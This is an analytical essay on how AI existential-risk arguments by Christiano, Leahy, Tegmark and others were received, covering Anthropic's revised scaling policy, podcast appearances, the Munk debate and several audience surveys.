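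In its original policy, Anthropic said that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that commitment in the third version, published on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Shapero (2026) in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

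Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave a similar reason, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Patel had raised this problem in 2023, and METR had written an exception for it. But METR still wanted a developer to keep the safe standard in view and admit when it was breaking it, whereas Anthropic removed the pledge.

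Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap, risk reports with provisions for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. An outside reviewer could still notice a serious danger and say so. By 8 July the company had revised the policy four more times.

Leahy and his allies were right that a voluntary pledge would not hold against competition. Christiano had never claimed it would hold everywhere, and had said his main concern was whether companies would adopt good policies and implement them effectively. But he had expected preliminary policies like Anthropic's to make a pause more likely if protections were late. That benefit is much smaller now that the company most closely associated with the idea has dropped the commitment.

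The rewrite does not show that campaigning only for a moratorium would have worked better. Some critics believed that governments had one chance to act and that a weak policy would waste it. The supporter who dismissed questions about motives believed the opposite, that small measures make larger ones easier. The three laws that followed the voluntary policies fit the supporter's view, but none amounts to the worldwide moratorium the critics wanted. Nobody knows whether the critics could have got one if Christiano had joined them.

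### Role, audience and belief

The three men's jobs could also explain much of this. Christiano advised AI companies and was one of Anthropic's trustees, so he had reason to propose something companies might accept. Leahy's CoEm plan needed governments to hold back faster rivals, and Tegmark's institute campaigned for public action. Holden Karnofsky, who had also worked to get the policies adopted, had closer ties to Anthropic. He disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in the company.

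Their audiences affected what they emphasised. METR was writing partly for developers who might adopt a policy, and at first did not make clear enough that regulation was still necessary. Christiano said more about the advantages of a pause when Patel and his own readers asked. Leahy told Tegmark's institute that everyone would die by default, but conceded more to Hotz, who challenged him.

Their beliefs did not simply follow their jobs, however. Christiano has since worked for the US government and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, where he might have been expected to sound reassuring, but he has become more alarmed. Leahy has moved from running a company to full-time campaigning, and his central argument has changed little. *The Ideology Behind AI* (Nonzero, July 2026) described his case against any attempt to build superintelligence. That position is compatible with his earlier work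 on CoEm, which was supposed to stop at about human ability.

People also choose jobs that suit what they already believe. Someone who expects companies to race regardless of their promises is unlikely to spend months helping to write those promises. In the spring of 2023, months before METR published its proposal, Christiano had already given his 50% estimate for a world without efforts to prevent takeover, so he did not invent that uncertainty to defend responsible scaling policies in the autumn.

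## What hosts and audiences found credible, from 2023 to 2026

Nobody appears to have run the kind of study needed to find out which guests listeners believed. A researcher would have to assign listeners at random to hear Yudkowsky, Christiano, Leahy, Tegmark or an interview about something unrelated. Random assignment should make the groups much alike at the start, so a large difference in their opinions afterwards would probably come from the interviews.

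The experiment would have to be fairly big. Suppose the changes in people's estimates of the chance of disaster after an interview have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The researcher would then need about 250 people per guest for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two guests' average effects. With the fifth group, that makes 1,250 people, each listening for at least an hour and a half.

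Asking listeners one question afterwards would not be enough either, because trusting a speaker, believing in the danger and wanting to do something about it are different reactions. A listener who had believed since February that everyone would die could trust Christiano completely and come away less worried. Another could find Leahy irritating and still lie awake worrying about what he said. Most researchers have measured only belief.

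### Four guests on Bankless

Bankless offers the closest comparison, because one show interviewed four people about the same danger in about four months. It leaves out Tegmark.

| Guest | General release in 2023 | Title | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 20 February | *We're All Gonna Die* | Adams and Hoffman |
| Robin Hanson | 17 April | *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die* | Adams and Hoffman |
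| Paul Christiano | 24 April | *How to Solve AI Alignment* | Adams and Hoffman |
| Connor Leahy | 26 June | *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb* | Hoffman |

Episode titles set the tone before any guest spoke, and the hosts adjusted them. Subscribers received the Hanson interview on 15 April as Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023). Everyone else got it two days later as Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*, which opens with the attack on Yudkowsky. Christiano's episode also circulated as *Interview with Paul Christiano: How We Prevent the AI's from Killing us*, which sounds much more frightening than a title about solving alignment.

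Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was there to reassure people, and he did so by listing the assumptions he saw in Yudkowsky's story. One AI among many has to find a way to improve itself that beats everything the rest of the world is doing. The method has to work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working through perhaps ten orders of magnitude of improvement, while the AI's owners notice nothing. The AI also has to turn from a tool into an agent with plans, and its goals have to change a lot along the way. Hanson thought each assumption was somewhat unlikely and the combination quite unlikely. He conceded that anyone who thinks hard about the distant future will find something scary in it.

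In his introduction to that episode, Hoffman told Bankless listeners that Hanson was easy to follow because, like Yudkowsky, he reasoned in linear, logical steps. He then told Hanson that Yudkowsky had led the hosts and many of their listeners along a "simple and logical path" to the brink. Hoffman admired this quality in both men, though they had reached opposite conclusions. An argument that is easy to follow may still start from false premises, and a listener who judged by clarity alone could not have chosen between the two.

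The hosts' accounts of their own reactions were not very reliable. Adams told Hanson that the February interview with Yudkowsky had given both hosts an existential crisis. But in the introduction to that episode, recorded soon after the interview, Hoffman said he tended to shrug such things off and was surprised at how hard it had hit Adams. Adams also wanted to discuss whether Yudkowsky or Hanson had the stronger case, but he saved that for a debrief, a separate recording for paying subscribers. The hosts had released their Yudkowsky debrief, Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), to everyone, and its description read "so good, we had to share".

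Hanson does not seem to have reassured Hoffman for long. Five days after the general release, Hoffman was "sounding the alarm" over Christiano's 10–20% estimate. This may be because Christiano had run a team at OpenAI, or because Hoffman had never stopped worrying.

The hosts' financial choices are a little more informative than their compliments. When Bankless sold digital collectibles of the Yudkowsky episode, it promised 10% of the proceeds to his institute. For Christiano's episode, the 10% went to Bankless's own affiliated community organisation. The difference could mean that Yudkowsky had convinced the hosts that his work mattered most, or just that the first interview on the subject felt like a special occasion.

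Dwarkesh Patel's responses to Yudkowsky and Christiano allow a second comparison with a single host. Patel spent four hours offering Yudkowsky reasons why AI might not kill everyone. In his description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had explained why Patel was wrong, then directed listeners to a debate over "the main reasons I still think doom is unlikely". Later that year he accepted part of Christiano's technical work without verifying it. Patel was much better prepared than Adams, and he could admire Yudkowsky's answers without accepting the conclusion.

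View counts are a poor measure of what audiences found credible. A copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023)'s Yudkowsky episode shows 294,537 views but doesn't date the count. Comparing guests would require counts for all four episodes at the same age, since a video released in February has had two more months to collect views than one released in April. Even then, the counts would measure reach rather than credibility, because YouTube counts viewers who came to laugh at Yudkowsky the same way as viewers he frightened. A title announcing that everyone will die will also attract clicks whoever the guest is.

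Comments express opinions, but only those of the few people who write them. One listener called Leahy annoying after his debate with Joscha Bach, and there is no way to tell how many others agreed.

### The Munk Debate

An audience vote includes people who would never write a comment. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a public debate series based in Toronto, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark argued for it with Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who had shared that award and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, and then all four argued for about 40 minutes.

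Before the debate, 67% of voters supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers showed a final result of 61% to 39% at the end of the debate video, which they later corrected to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because under the debate's rules the side that gains votes wins.

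Tegmark therefore lost the debate even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with him. His side also started with a disadvantage that the format doesn't correct for, because it could win converts only from the third of voters who opposed the motion, while LeCun and Mitchell could win them from the other two-thirds.

The second vote was also unreliable. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently failed and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Nobody outside the organising team knows how many people replied. If 300 did, the margin of error would be about five points either way, more than the whole swing. People who answered the email may also differ from those who didn't. Von Wendt supported Tegmark's side, so he had a reason to look for faults in the vote, but he also noted evidence pointing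 the other way. A show of hands among the people visible behind the stage looked to him almost like a tie.

Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, but this net change does not show how many people changed their minds. If 13% of the audience had abandoned the motion and 10% had come round to it, support would have fallen by the same amount, with almost a quarter of the audience changing sides. The votes therefore do not support the claim, which Munk Debates (2023) later attributed to a news article, that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions.

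Von Wendt's explanation for the result was that LeCun could seem like the moderate on the stage. Tegmark and Bengio held nearly identical views, and Mitchell dismissed the whole idea as science fiction. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought people would keep it under control. Von Wendt suggested that Bengio would have done better with Yudkowsky beside him. This is highly speculative, as he said, but Christiano may have gained in the same way from appearing on Bankless after Yudkowsky.

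In von Wendt's summary of the speakers' positions, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, a figure he had not given Fridman in April and did not give Albergotti in September. The summary needs some care because von Wendt first listed Bengio's 10–50% as a probability of existential catastrophe, until Bengio wrote in to say that it was for superhuman AI. Bengio got the figure from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

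Other viewers of the debate disagreed about Tegmark. One thought he and Bengio had the stronger arguments but missed easy chances to use them. Another complained that Tegmark kept appealing to authority and regretted that the organisers had invited him, but still moved towards Bengio's view. The audience voted on the motion, not on individual speakers, so the vote can't show whether Tegmark or Bengio was more persuasive.

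### Seven news items in April 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, ran a more controlled test in the same spring. Its researchers recruited 350 Americans online and showed each of seven news items to 50 of them. Before and after seeing the item, participants ranked three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

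Awareness of AI as a possible cause rose for 52% of those who saw the item from The Economist. The figure was 48% each for Yudkowsky's article in Time and the CNN and CNBC items, and about 30% for the two Fox News items. Fifty people saw each item, so the difference between The Economist's item and Yudkowsky's article was two people.

| Item | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk, in points | Rise in mean concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
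|---|---|---|
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 4 | 0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article raised readers' estimate the most, but it raised their concern less than The Economist and CNN did. So even within one small study, whether the most alarming writer was the most effective depends on what readers were asked.

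The Observatory's researchers thought trust in the outlet explained much of the pattern. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox groups. But trust in the outlet can hardly explain why Yudkowsky's Time article raised the mean estimate by about seven points more than the other Time article, while both raised concern by the same amount. Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, co-wrote the less effective article, so this result did not favor the Observatory's own work.

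That seven-point gap could be due to chance. If people's changes in estimate vary by the 20 points assumed earlier, comparing groups of 50 reliably detects only differences of about 11 points or more. The items also differed in length, format and content, not just author, and longer articles tended to raise awareness more.

The study had no control group. People who have just read that AI might wipe out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what could do so, so some of the increase may only reflect their memory of what they read. The researchers did not question participants again weeks later, but they recommended that someone do so.

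The researchers do not name Christiano, Leahy or Tegmark in their discussion of the results. They did not test podcasts, but listed them among the topics for future studies.

The share of participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any item rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is a rise of 78%. People who heard an interview in the spring were therefore more likely to have already encountered the idea than those who heard one in the winter.

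### The Harvard talk of March 2026

The study of an event most like a long interview took place three years later. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys given to attendees before and after the event. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys.

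Attendees' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because attendees chose among seven ranges and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to the next range, "60–80%". The 50% and 70% are the midpoints of those ranges.

| How much the attendee had heard before | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
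|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, starting with much the same ones as everyone else and finishing with higher ones. Of the ten self-described experts, eight did not change their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use Kestin's counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. A simpler possibility, given that most experts did not change their estimates, is that they had already heard the arguments.

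People who know little about the subject are not always so easily alarmed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The newcomers at Harvard had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, whereas AI researchers who have never read about alignment may have avoided it because they think it is nonsense.

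The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely without interference. The answers are therefore more comparable to Christiano's 2023 takeover estimate of 50%, which assumed no policy effort to prevent one, than to his overall estimate of 22%. The original version did not include this assumption, and the AI researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

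After about an hour with one speaker, attendees were also more confident in their estimates of a probability that researchers have argued over for years. Newcomers, who were among the least informed people in the room, became a good deal more confident, and their increase was the largest. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They probably had, but a persuasive talk makes people more confident whether or not it is right.

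The study has two larger problems as evidence about the podcast guests. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, and although he and Kestin report the study's limits frankly, somebody without a book to promote should repeat it. The study also had no other speaker for comparison. The results suggest that a confident warning of extinction can shift willing listeners' views, but someone giving Christiano's percentages to the same audience might have shifted them as much or more.

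### Tests of written arguments

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, and Nathan Young compared eleven short arguments by polling about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of the arguments, rated it and gave a new estimate. Grace published the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. She called the poll "small and scrappy" and did not say how she decided who saw which argument.

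In the main round of Grace's poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3%. At Harvard a similar share, 39%, changed their answers, but nearly five people went up for each one who went down, compared with four for every three in Grace's poll. So the hour with Soares probably had an effect beyond the random drift that comes from asking people the same question twice, though his audience had also chosen to be there.

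One of the eleven arguments was a fake. Grace introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was among the three worst at raising estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Listeners' answers are therefore a poor guide to which podcast guest was convincing, since people may call an argument compelling out of politeness or without having followed it.

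Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first round, Grace listed some under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When she removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. If the same happens with audio, it matters a great deal whether the host mostly developed the guest's points, as Fridman did with Tegmark, or spent much of the interview objecting to them, as Greenberg did with Leahy. Soares also faced counterarguments at Harvard and still raised his audience's estimates, but he was there to answer them, while nobody answered the ones in Grace's poll.

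The argument from expert opinion, that experts gave substantial credence (for example 5%) to human extinction, did worst of all. The median participant had started at 11%, and a reader of the post suggested that people had simply moved towards the experts' number. Grace did not test this explanation, but it could also apply to Christiano's 10–20% on Bankless. Listeners who start above or below a guest's number may all move towards it, and if they do, the average change will reflect where they started more than whether they believed him.

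The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity becoming uncontrollable, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a second, cleverer species ranked lower, and these include Tegmark's comparison with Neanderthals and Leahy's with chimps. Christiano's point that people might ruin their future through a very fast transition, without any AI taking over, is closer to the arguments about human activity. The differences were small, so they are at most a reason to test the three men's arguments directly.

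Grace also found that participants gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. Figures from studies with different answer formats, such as the Harvard survey and the Observatory's, are therefore hard to compare.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, reports a larger test, with 1,063 respondents, of which messages would move people to act. Existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper attributes existential risk's poor result partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth. Leahy's shift towards talking about jobs fits these findings.

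These results are compatible with the Harvard ones. A person can raise his estimate of the chance of extinction to 70%, agree that preventing it should be a global priority and still do nothing, because he cannot see what difference he would make. People can picture themselves losing a job. But the test used short messages, and a theme that fails in one might do better in a two-hour conversation with someone the listener has come to like.

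### Whether hedging costs trust

Christiano hedged far more than the other guests, so it would help to know whether listeners trust speakers less for admitting uncertainty. Psychologists have tested this in randomised experiments, though none of those described here was about AI.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues showed people facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the facts were. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly lowered their trust in the numbers and the source. Most of the loss came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

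Those were facts about the present or the past, whereas a doom probability is a forecast. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons had participants predict an uncertain event after hearing from an adviser and then judge the advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain.

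People disliked advisers who seemed to doubt their own competence, but giving a probability did not create that impression by itself. An adviser can therefore say confidently that there is a 70% chance of something.

If these findings carry over, Christiano should have lost little trust by giving a 10–20% estimate on Bankless. His remark to Patel that his numbers were "pretty made up" was much closer to the kind of statement participants rated lower. Tegmark and Leahy often sounded certain without giving a number, and the experiments give no reason to think either would have lost trust by adding a percentage.

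These experimental findings may not apply to podcasts about AI risk. People can imagine checking a prediction about an ordinary event, and they have no strong wish to disbelieve an unemployment figure. A claim that everyone might die is harder to imagine checking, and people have a stronger wish to disbelieve it. A frightened listener could take an estimate of 10–20% as reassurance, or as proof that even the experts are guessing. Participants in such experiments also read only a few lines, while podcast listeners spend hours hearing how someone talks, jokes and handles hard questions.

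### What a ranking of the guests would mix together

Even if a ranking put Christiano first for credibility, it would not show that hedging works. Listeners might have believed him because of his record at OpenAI, which neither Leahy nor Tegmark could match and which his hosts mentioned before he spoke. A researcher could separate the two effects by recording one actor reading the same argument with and without the percentages, playing each version to a different group, and telling half of each group that the speaker had worked at OpenAI.

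The show also matters, because some hosts object more than others and because people choose their podcasts. Someone who listens to three hours on neural networks already differs from someone who wanted cryptocurrency news and heard Yudkowsky instead.

Even on one show, the audience differed between episodes, because regular Bankless listeners had heard Yudkowsky before they heard Christiano, and the two episodes had different kinds of titles.

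The news also changed between these appearances. When Yudkowsky spoke in February, GPT-4 was still a rumour. By the time Christiano appeared in April, GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a month and newspapers had covered the pause letter. Leahy appeared in late June, a few weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Listeners who found Leahy easier to believe than Yudkowsky may have been influenced by that May statement.
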